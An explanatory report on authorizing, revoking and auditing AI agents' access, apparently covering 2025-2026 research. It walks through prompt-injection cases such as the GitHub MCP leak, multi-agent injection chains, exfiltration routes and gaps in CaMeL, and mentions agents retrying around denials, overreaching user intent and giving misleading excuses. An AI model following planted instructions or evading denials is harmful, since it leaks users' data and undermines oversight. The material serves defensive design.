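*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of code review, found a similar decline. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same repositories over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that an agent's work was good, so the rise in approvals doesn't prove carelessness.

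Even an attentive user can't make a good decision if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action could do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

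### Fewer questions

Alice could approve a plan before the agent starts work. To fix the broken build, the agent might plan to read the build log, find the failing test, change the code in one folder and run the build again. Alice can check that no step deletes anything or sends anything to an outsider. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they read plans more closely, although they may reject many plans because of design rather than security.

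Alice approves the plan before anyone has found the fault, so the plan will be either vague or likely to change. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision, and asking again only when the agent needs more access or it is unclear what the user authorized. The software shouldn't guess that an approval extends further. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so even forty approvals from Alice are poor evidence that she wants the next request approved automatically.

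Another option is to ask a person to approve only consequential actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends allowing low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and keeping some forbidden. In a simulation described in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), each question tires the reviewer, so a system that asks about everything can let more harm through than one that asks selectively. The simulation did not involve real reviewers.

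Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, a language model that judges each action. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude can read files, and edit them inside the project, without a check, partly because version control can undo the edits. The classifier compares every other action with what the user asked for. In Anthropic's first tests, on a sample of 10,000 real actions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

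In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

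In the later study, the classifier did much better than people, blocking 89% of the commands that the testers saw. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about ambiguous consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial. If Alice refuses one command that deletes a folder, the assistant may try a different command with the same effect. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

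### Why a click in the agent's window isn't authorization

Suppose the assistant shows Alice a box in its own window that reads "Delete this branch?" and she clicks "yes". The hosting service receives the assistant's request, but no evidence that she agreed. A faulty program could send the same request after she clicked "no", and a program controlled by an attacker could show her one operation and request another.

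Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid agents to treat such a click as sufficient authorization. The final decision belongs to the authorization server, and the click has to lead to a grant from that server which other systems can verify. The agent can get one through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard for asking the user through a separate channel:

1. The assistant asks the authorization server for permission to delete the branch on Alice's behalf.
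2. The server sends a notification to an app on her phone.
3. She approves or refuses it there.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token for the deletion.
5. The hosting service checks the token and deletes the branch.

The assistant can't forge the approval unless it also controls her phone or the server. The approval box in the assistant's own window is still useful, because a properly working assistant will wait for her answer.

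A separate channel protects Alice's answer, but she can still approve a notification on her phone as absent-mindedly as a prompt on her screen. If the notification shows the assistant's own description of the request, a hijacked assistant can describe the deletion as routine maintenance. It would be safer for the server to write the message based on the permission requested.

CIBA works poorly in the middle of a task because it is designed for the agent to start the exchange, but the need for Alice's consent may first arise in a service behind one of the agent's tools.

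### A task that outlives its permission

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to investigate a fault and, at six o'clock, email the supplier a summary of the affected customers' tickets. At three, her manager takes her off the project, and an administrator revokes the assistant's access token. If the service checks that the token is still valid, the assistant can't fetch any more tickets. But parts of the task may still continue.

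| What remains | Why revoking the token may not stop it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An email waiting in a queue | The mail server accepted it before three and may not check again | Cancelling it, or checking the permission again just before sending |
| Tickets saved in the assistant's memory | The assistant no longer needs the service to read them | Deleting the copies or restricting their use |
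| A sub-agent searching the code | It has its own token | Revoking that token as well |

If the email has already reached the supplier, revoking the agent's access can't recall it. Zhou and Zhang describe a more confusing case, in which a request times out and nobody knows whether it succeeded. Revoking access prevents a second attempt but doesn't show what happened to the first. Somebody has to check the mail server, and until the result is known, the company should assume that the email may have been sent.

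The administrator also cannot rely on a stop button. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six popular open-source agent frameworks and found that in all six, some actions could take effect after a cancellation or timeout, or during a pause for approval.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that a task can continue even after the agent has acknowledged the cancellation, its process has ended and the server has revoked its token. The paper proposes retiring the original grant, then placing a "fence" at every service that could still act on it to refuse further work under that grant. The system reports that the task's authority has ended only when every service has accounted for its unfinished work, and it never treats a missing response as success. Otherwise, it reports either that something is still live or that it can't tell.

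In the tests, a scheduled action still went through after the task was cancelled, and also after the grant was retired without fences. With fences in place, the action failed. The method needs outside services to cooperate, but the tests involved no real ones. If a supplier's system offers no way to block or check on old work, the answer for that system will remain "can't tell".

### Expiry, signals and delegation graphs

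The simplest way to withdraw access is to let a short-lived token expire, which Kasselman and colleagues describe as an alternative to explicit revocation. But a fast agent can do a lot before then. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest counting operations rather than minutes:

operations after withdrawal = v × (L + d)

Here v is the number of operations per second, L is the token's lifetime, and d is the delay before the issuer learns that access has been withdrawn. Suppose the assistant performs two operations a second, its tokens last five minutes, and the issuer learns of the withdrawal after ten seconds. If the assistant gets one last token just before the issuer finds out, it can perform 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 operations after the withdrawal.

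The OpenID Shared Signals Framework can shorten the wait by letting systems subscribe to notices about events such as a revoked session or a disabled account. If the hosting service receives a notice after ten seconds and acts at once, the assistant gets only 20 more requests through. Kasselman and colleagues forbid recipients to keep using saved decisions that a notice has made invalid. But subscribing is optional, so an administrator has to know which services subscribe.

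An agent can narrow some tokens, such as Macaroons, without contacting a server. The issuer may not know that the narrower copies exist, which makes such tokens harder to withdraw individually. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) cites the OpenID Foundation's view that revocation across chains of such tokens is "largely unsolved."

Someone also has to decide which agents should lose access. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organization withdraws its manager's grant. The export should fail if it depended entirely on that grant, but may go ahead if the agent has an independent one.

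VERA turns this idea into a rule for whole networks of agents. It treats the agents and their delegations as a graph G, in which reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point. If somebody withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Withdrawing a delegation should cut off only the agents that had a valid chain of delegation before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. Suppose Alice's assistant and Bob's agent both delegate to a log reader, which delegates in turn to a search agent at the supplier. If the delegation from Alice's assistant is withdrawn, the log reader and the search agent should both keep working for Bob. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn link would stop them both. If Bob had never delegated to the log reader, both should lose access, but a system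 that covers only Alice's company would fail to cut off the supplier's search agent.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on workflows they had built in LangGraph, a popular agent framework. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, cutting off everything below the link wrongly stopped that agent every time, while VERA never did. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another domain, cutting off only agents in the same domain left at least one agent with access it should have lost. The tests show that the rule gives the intended answer, but they did not measure how often real companies share agents in this way.

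Withdrawals can also interact. If Alice's and Bob's sides both withdraw their delegations, the log reader should stop. But neither withdrawal alone would stop it, because the other delegation would still stand. A system that evaluates each withdrawal separately and combines the results will therefore revoke nothing. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have been stopped in about 21% of cases.

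VERA doesn't cover how news of a withdrawal reaches the services, so a company would still need signals or short lifetimes. Zhu and Wang address a subtler danger. The log reader may rightly keep its access because of Bob, but it shouldn't use that access to finish Alice's cancelled job. In their scheme, the job can continue only if the system explicitly reassigns it to a grant that is still valid and covers the work.

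### Access that depends on continuing evidence

Companies usually withdraw access when a person's job changes or something goes wrong. In November 2026, Shajari proposed that an agent's access should also shrink when the evidence for trusting it no longer applies. The proposal, called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), starts with a ceiling that a responsible person sets. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority depends on evidence such as test results. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

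valid(e, t) and applicable(e, conditions at t)

If Alice's company tests the assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then switches it to Qwen3.5-397B, the results are still valid for the old model but don't describe the new one. Under ACCA, the software would identify which claims depended on those tests, such as "this assistant can safely change code without review". The company's policy would then determine how much authority the assistant keeps. It might have to propose its changes to Alice until somebody had tested the new model.

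In Shajari's simulated trading tests, the agent had a ceiling of $30,000 per order and began with permission to place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the conditions the agent had been tested in, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated orders. It regained its authority when the market returned to those conditions. The agent itself stayed the same throughout. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the same evidence left the agent able to place live orders of up to $5,000, so the evidence alone doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

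ACCA can respond only to changes that it detects and that somebody has linked to the evidence. Shajari describes the automatic collection and assessment of evidence as an open research problem. ACCA would also have trouble detecting that an assistant had just followed a planted instruction, because the model and its test results would be the same as before. Detecting this would require monitoring the agent's behaviour, which the design allows for but the experiments didn't include.

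### What a log entry needs

Suppose an investigator finds, months later, that somebody deleted the folder `old-tests`. A useful record would answer these questions:

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent, the running copy, the model version and a fingerprint of the prompt | agent-4417, copy 3 |
| For whom? | The user or system that delegated the task | alice |
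| Under which grant? | The token's identifier, its scope, the version of the grant, and who approved it and how | Grant 208, version 3, approved by phone at 09:02 |
| On what input? | The request, and the documents the agent had read before it acted | Alice's message, build log 5512 |
| What happened? | The operation, the resource, the access decision and the result | Delete `old-tests`, allowed, completed |
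| When, and in which task? | The time and a number that all the systems share | 09:14:07, task 7731 |
| Did the access change? | Any later restriction or revocation, and its cause | Revoked at 15:00, user left project |

The minimum list from Kasselman and colleagues covers most of this, including revocations and their causes, but doesn't explicitly require the grant or the input. Without the grant, the investigator can see that the server allowed the deletion, but not whose approval it relied on. The investigator also needs the input to check whether the assistant had just read a planted instruction.

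No single system is likely to have the whole record. The hosting service's log shows which token it accepted, but not what the assistant had read. The assistant's program records what the assistant read, but an attacker who controls that program may be able to alter its log. An investigator can use the shared task number to compare the two logs. Kasselman and colleagues require that tampering with logs be detectable, and a company can make tampering harder by immediately sending each entry to a system that the assistant can't edit.

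Logs can leak, too, so Kasselman and colleagues advise services to record a token's identifier or fingerprint rather than the full token. Inputs may include customers' details, so the company can put a fingerprint of each document in the main log and keep the text in a more restricted store for as long as an investigation might need it.

### Why a complete log may not show intent

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could produce the same log entry for `old-tests`. The assistant may have understood that Alice wanted a working build and been too quick to decide that the folder was in the way. It may have mistaken the folder for one of its own temporary folders. It may have followed an instruction planted in the build log. Or the model may have been pursuing its own goal.

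The recorded input helps distinguish between these explanations. If the assistant had read nothing suspicious, a planted instruction becomes unlikely. But finding one doesn't prove that it caused the deletion. If the company has kept the inputs and can still use the same version of the model, it could run the task several times in a test environment, with and without the planted text. If the assistant deletes the folder only when the text is present, that is good evidence that the text caused the deletion, though not proof, because a model's choices can vary from run to run.

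The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input because the agent could produce a persuasive excuse, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. An investigator who reads those messages afterwards should be equally wary.

Alice's intent may be just as unclear. A log can show that she approved `python3 setup.py` at 09:13, but not that she knew the script would delete a folder. If the log also includes the exact text of the approval prompt, the investigator can at least judge whether she could have known.

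## What can go wrong when every permission is correct?

When the assistant deleted `old-tests`, its token may have been valid and the deletion within the token's scope, even though nobody at Alice's company wanted the folder gone. An access check determines whether the assistant may delete the folder, but not where the idea to delete it came from. Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed.

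### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

The billing records were in the same directory. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the bills.

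Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given write. Blocking the billing file's name wouldn't have protected the directory's other sensitive files, and some people had good reason to send output to that directory. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

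Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write its output there.

### Why prompt injection is a permission problem

Alice's assistant becomes a confused deputy when it follows an instruction that a stranger has planted in an issue. The assistant then uses Alice's authority to carry out an action the stranger chose. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this as an authorized agent being used in a way that was not intended.

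*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* demonstrates this with a simulated payment system. The test supplied a tool call, of the kind a hijacked model might produce, to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain, a popular agent framework, carried it out by default because the tool existed and the input had the right format. A separate check refused the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on a list of verified accounts.

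An agent is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which writes were for the user and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. A language model may not reliably distinguish Alice's request from the stranger's text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and that its authority may have passed through several people, agents and services.

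*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent has a permission that the user lacks. Checking both the user's and the agent's permissions prevents this, but does little against planted instructions, because Alice herself is allowed to read her private code and post in public repositories.

### The GitHub case

In May 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs used GitHub's own MCP server to demonstrate the problem. The attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used some private demonstration repositories and a public one where anyone could file an issue. The researchers filed an issue containing a planted instruction, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues.

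The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary, plans to move abroad and private project names. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow".

The attack didn't need a bug in the server. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could reach the private data because the server worked through the user's account. Several permission boundaries would have changed the outcome:

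| Boundary | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to the public repository | Contains it, because the agent can't read the private repositories or open a pull request |
| Read and write access to the public repository | Protects the private repositories, but the agent can still post unwanted changes |
| Read-only access to every repository | Blocks the pull request, but private data still reaches the model and could leave through another tool |
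| One repository per session | Blocks the move from the public repository to a private one |

The read-only token fits the request best. Invariant Labs, however, considers ordinary tokens too rigid and suggests the one-repository rule, which its own product enforces. That rule is more convenient when the user's next task concerns another repository, but it would block any task that needs two at once.

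### At most two of three

Coding assistants ordinarily read public issues, read private code and open pull requests. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

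An agent can send stolen data to an attacker in ways that are easy to overlook. Willison points out that it can put the data in the web address of an image it loads, or in a link it gives the user to click.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
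- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file. Applied to Alice's assistant, the rule leaves three arrangements:

| Properties | Suitable task | What the assistant must do without |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Compare public bug reports with private code and report to Alice | Changing files or sending anything to outsiders |
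| A and C | Answer questions in a public repository | Private data and sensitive systems |
| B and C | Change private code on a colleague's instructions | Text from strangers |

To enforce the rule, the system that grants permissions has to remember what the session has already had. If H is the set of properties so far and N is the set that a new permission would add, it refuses the permission when

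H ∪ N = {A, B, C}

Taking away access to private code doesn't remove what the model has already read. In the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, a property such as "has read private code" therefore stays with the session until the system discards the agent's context. Sub-agents inherit the property, and an agent can't clear it by asking for a new session.

Meta allows an agent's capabilities to change safely during a session. The agent can browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

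The rule limits the worst outcomes, but planted text can still lead the assistant to put false statements in a report to Alice. The rule is also hard to follow when fixing the broken build, because the assistant needs all three properties: the build log may contain messages from outside components, the code is private, and the repair changes it. Meta's solution is human approval or another reliable check, but people approve too readily for their approval to offer much protection. Splitting the repair between two sessions helps only if no stranger's text passes from one to the other.

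### Following data after the agent has read it

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and keeps the labels attached as software copies, combines or summarises it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use the labels U for untrusted and S for secret. Anything computed from two values x and y carries the labels of both:

label(result) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

Tools can then reject data based on its labels. A tool that posts publicly might reject anything labelled S, and an email tool might reject a recipient's address labelled U. The assistant could read private code and still post a summary of public issues, as long as none of the code influenced the summary. The Rule of Two would forbid that whole session.

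This doesn't work well in an ordinary agent, where one model reads everything. Once the model had read one public issue and one private file, everything it wrote would carry both labels, so it couldn't publish any of it.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by using two models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of the open issues to be emailed to Bob. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it would work like this:

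1. A planning model reads Alice's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the issues. It writes a short program:

```
issues  = list_issues("web-team/shop", state="open")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", issues)
send_email("bob@work.example", summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A quarantined model reads the issues and returns a summary. It has no tools.
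4. The interpreter records where each value came from and, before each tool call, checks the company's policies on what may go where.

A planted instruction to copy the email to a stranger may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't add a step to the program. The planted text can still corrupt the summary. If the program has a conditional step, such as "email Bob if any issue is urgent", the text can also influence whether that step runs.

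### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests support the claim about attacks better than the one about performance.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL scored only 27.5% for useful work. PromptArmor, which filters planted instructions out of the text, let 7.5% of attacks through and scored 90% for useful work. A company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for low-stakes work, though a filter could still miss a new attack.

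*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents with five models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent.

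Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data. Planning in advance suits the issue summary better than the broken build.

Those tests also ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so they measured only the effect of separating planning from reading. According to Garby and colleagues, switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the useful work it completes on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Leaving the checks off avoids that loss, but a valid program could then send private data to the wrong person.

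Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to "yes" and changes it to "no" unless the customer's balance is high. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then reveal that the balance is high by sending an email if `rich` is "yes" and sending nothing otherwise. An outsider would have trouble getting CaMeL's planner to write such a program, because the planner reads only trusted text. Still, the example shows that CaMeL can't guarantee against leaks in every program.

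Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents with label tracking built in. A computer-checked proof establishes that, unless the program explicitly relaxes a label, secret inputs can affect what an outside observer sees only through whether the program finishes. An agent built in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers how labels travel, so someone still has to label the data correctly and decide what each tool may accept.

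### Safe agents, unsafe team

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. In the applicant database, they had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent fetched the records, and the coordinating agent had them summarised without its own planner reading them. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

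Across 949 attacks on each of the five models, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL. Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another in this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped them all with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the score by a further 3.2 points.

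The averages depend heavily on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Attenuation helps in some of these cases. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a coordinator that may only read invoices passes a planted payment request to a finance agent. The payment goes through because the request didn't carry the coordinator's read-only limit. The notification agent is harder to restrict because sending messages is its job.

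### Agents that approve or influence others

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how a compromised agent with few privileges can also steer a more privileged one by forging a message that the latter accepts as legitimate.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege misses such risks because it examines one identity at a time. An agent that can't open a sensitive file may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Parisel calls this gatekeeping. Agents whose permissions are harmless individually may also be dangerous together. For example, one agent might read strangers' messages and customer records, while another publishes whatever appears in a shared folder. Each could satisfy the Rule of Two, but together they have all three properties.

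Parisel therefore proposes "least autonomy" as an addition to least privilege. An agent's effective autonomy includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents. This definition deliberately assumes the worst case, since an agent that can influence another can't necessarily command it.

Suppose Alice's company uses two agents to release software:

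| | Assistant | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| May | Write code, write the test report, publish an approved release | Read the test report and the release rules, approve a release |
| May not | Approve a release | Write code, publish a release |

Neither agent has a permission it doesn't need, and the assistant can't approve its own work. But an instruction planted in an issue could make the assistant add harmful code and report that all tests passed. The reviewer would read the report and approve the code, and the assistant would publish it, even though every access check gave the correct answer.

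Parisel's method looks for two links. The reviewer's approval unlocks an action of the assistant's, and the assistant writes something the reviewer reads. The method counts the second link only if the agents' permissions reach far enough across the company. It measures the distance between two resources as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources: 0 for the whole company, 1 for a division and 2 for a department. The strength of the link is the greatest distance between any resource the assistant can write to and any resource the reviewer can read.

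If the code and the release rules belong to different departments of one division, and F is 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. That equals the threshold in Parisel's worked example, so the link counts and the method flags the pair. Both agents are well within that example's limit of 0.5 on individual authority, so a review of each agent's permissions could easily miss the danger.

Now suppose everything belongs to one department. The distance falls to 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, so the method no longer flags the pair, even though the planted instruction works as before. The company could set the threshold to zero so that every link counts, but then it would have many more warnings to examine.

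The method can also raise false alarms. It would flag the original pair even if the reviewer were a fixed program that ignored the report's wording and checked the results with the build server. Parisel treats a flagged pair as a reason for review, not as proof that an attack would work. The model leaves out time and conditional approvals, and Parisel illustrates it with an invented company instead of testing it on real agents.

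Multi-CaMeL would keep the assistant's report out of the reviewer's instructions, but the reviewer would still rely on a false test result. Restricting the reviewer's answer to "yes" or "no" wouldn't help. Zhou and Zhang point out that a one-word answer can release confidential data if the question is whether to approve the release. A better fix is to have the build server send the test results straight to the reviewer, so the assistant no longer writes the evidence for its own approval.

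## How can an outside service recognise an agent it did not create?

Alice's company can look up "agent-4417" in its registry because it created the agent and gave it a key. An online shop can't do this for the agent Alice uses at home to buy a kettle, because the shop didn't issue the agent's credential, can't inspect its software and has no contract with the vendor that runs it. If Alice has given the agent her password, the shop may not notice that an agent is logging in instead of Alice.

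According to NIST's consultation paper on its planned project, access by external agents from untrusted sources "will not be addressed under this initial effort". Astral (2026), an AI agent and the stated main author of a comment to NIST, quotes this passage and asks NIST to reconsider.

OAuth grants across organisations help only when the two sides already trust each other. A service can instead let any agent register itself automatically, but South warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients, because each agent gets a name without the service learning whose agent it is.

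The older clues are also weak. Programs send websites a line of text called the User-Agent to identify themselves, but anyone can copy it. An agent that works through an ordinary browser may also legitimately present itself as that browser so that pages display properly. Network addresses reveal little because cloud companies rent the same ones to many customers.

### Signed web requests

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method called Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works for Google. If Alice's agent came from a vendor at `shopper.example`, the method would work like this:

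1. The vendor creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent signs its request to the shop with the private key. The signature covers at least the shop's name, the vendor's address, and the times when the signature was made and expires.
3. The shop fetches the public key from the vendor's address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
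4. The shop applies its own rules to that address. It might allow the agent in, limit how many requests it sends, or block it.

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at `shopper.example` signed the request. It doesn't prove that the vendor is honest, that the agent is harmless or that anybody authorised the purchase. It also provides no evidence about Alice, because the protocol doesn't cover human users or delegation. A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a vendor publish a description of its agent, including its purpose and how often it makes requests, but the shop would still have to trust the vendor that the description is accurate.

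The minimum signature doesn't cover the page or the content of the request. Somebody who copied it from a request to view a kettle could attach it to an order for ten kettles at the same shop. The copy would work until the signature expired, and Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The thief would still need a way to pay, but the shop would attribute the order to the vendor's agent. An agent can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page and a fingerprint of the content. Signing these is optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. Before accepting an order, a shop would be wise to ask for a new signature that includes a one-time value.

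The shop also has to store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key on their own website, wait for the shop to fetch it, and then sign a request that names `shopper.example`. The shop would recognise the key and blame the wrong vendor, which would have no way to detect the mistake.

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. The vendor can remove the key from its website, but each shop will keep accepting it until the shop's copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's sample.

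The September 2026 text is the working group's first version of the protocol and isn't yet a standard. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI already signs requests from its browsing agent, Operator, while Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check such signatures.

### An authenticator tied to a person

The shop can use a signed request to identify which vendor's agent is calling, but not to confirm that Alice sent it. The FIDO Alliance, the group behind passkeys, started a working group on this problem in April 2026. It wants services to be able to verify that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* adds that the agent should be able to sign in without holding the user's credentials, and that users should be able to revoke its access.

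The group is still writing its specifications, so the details may change. Alice might use her passkey to approve an agent at a shop where she has an account. The agent would then sign in with a separate credential linked to her account. The shop could tell her clicks from the agent's requests, and she could cancel the agent's access without changing her password.

This doesn't tell the shop how much the agent may spend.

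### A signed limit on spending

A purchase mandate is a signed statement of what a shopper has authorised an agent to buy. Alice's might contain these invented fields, followed by a signature made with a key on her phone:

```
{
  "agent": "key-81c2",
  "purchase": "one electric kettle",
  "max_total": "60.00 USD",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-11"
}
```

As with a transaction token, changing the limit would invalidate the signature. If the shop asks for proof of possession, a stolen copy is useless without the private key that belongs to "key-81c2".

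Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are both designed to make a shopper's authorisation verifiable. The two companies gave them to FIDO's payments working group, which is using them as the starting point for a common specification.

Shops need more than a format for mandates, because a card payment also involves the shopper's bank and a card network. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that these parties don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to give them access to that information. Shops may have to support several systems in the meantime, and perhaps permanently. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

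### Identifiers without a central issuer

The shop can check that Alice's mandate matches a public key, but it needs a way to connect that key to Alice. One proposal uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials. A DID is a name that doesn't depend on a single issuing authority, and its holder can use a key to prove control of it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many web standards, approved the first version of the DID standard in 2022. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder. Alice's bank might sign one to confirm that the person with this key is a customer whose identity it has checked. The shop can verify the bank's signature without contacting the bank.

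SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends giving agents credentials of this kind, each granting a narrow permission. A chain of credentials would lead from the agent back to a legally responsible person or organisation. SpruceID sells the technology, and its comment proposes a demonstration comparing it with OAuth but reports no results. The digital identity wallets that the EU is introducing could hold such credentials. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and a group called WE BUILD regard the wallets as a foundation for trust in agents.

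DIDs already identify agents on the AT Protocol, the system underlying the social network Bluesky. Astral counts more than 40 AI agents there. An agent can move to another hosting company and keep its identifier and data.

Developers on that network have also proposed a way to check who runs an agent. The agent publishes a record that names its operator, and the operator publishes one that names the agent. Other people trust the claim only if the two records match, and either side can end the link by deleting its record. This prevents an agent from falsely naming a well-known company as its operator, but a swindler can still open two accounts and have each name the other. A shop that wants to know who is legally responsible for an agent therefore still needs an issuer that has checked the operator's identity.

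### One kettle, from the shop's side

Suppose all these systems worked, the shop supported them, and Alice's agent ordered a kettle for $52 plus $6 delivery, a total of $58.

| The shop's question | What it can verify | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A key published at `shopper.example` signed the order | The vendor is honest, and nobody has stolen the key or misled the agent |
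| Which person is behind it? | A bank has linked the key on the mandate to a customer | The bank checked properly, and Alice approved the mandate herself |
| May it spend this much? | $58 is below the $60 limit | The agent hasn't already used the mandate elsewhere |
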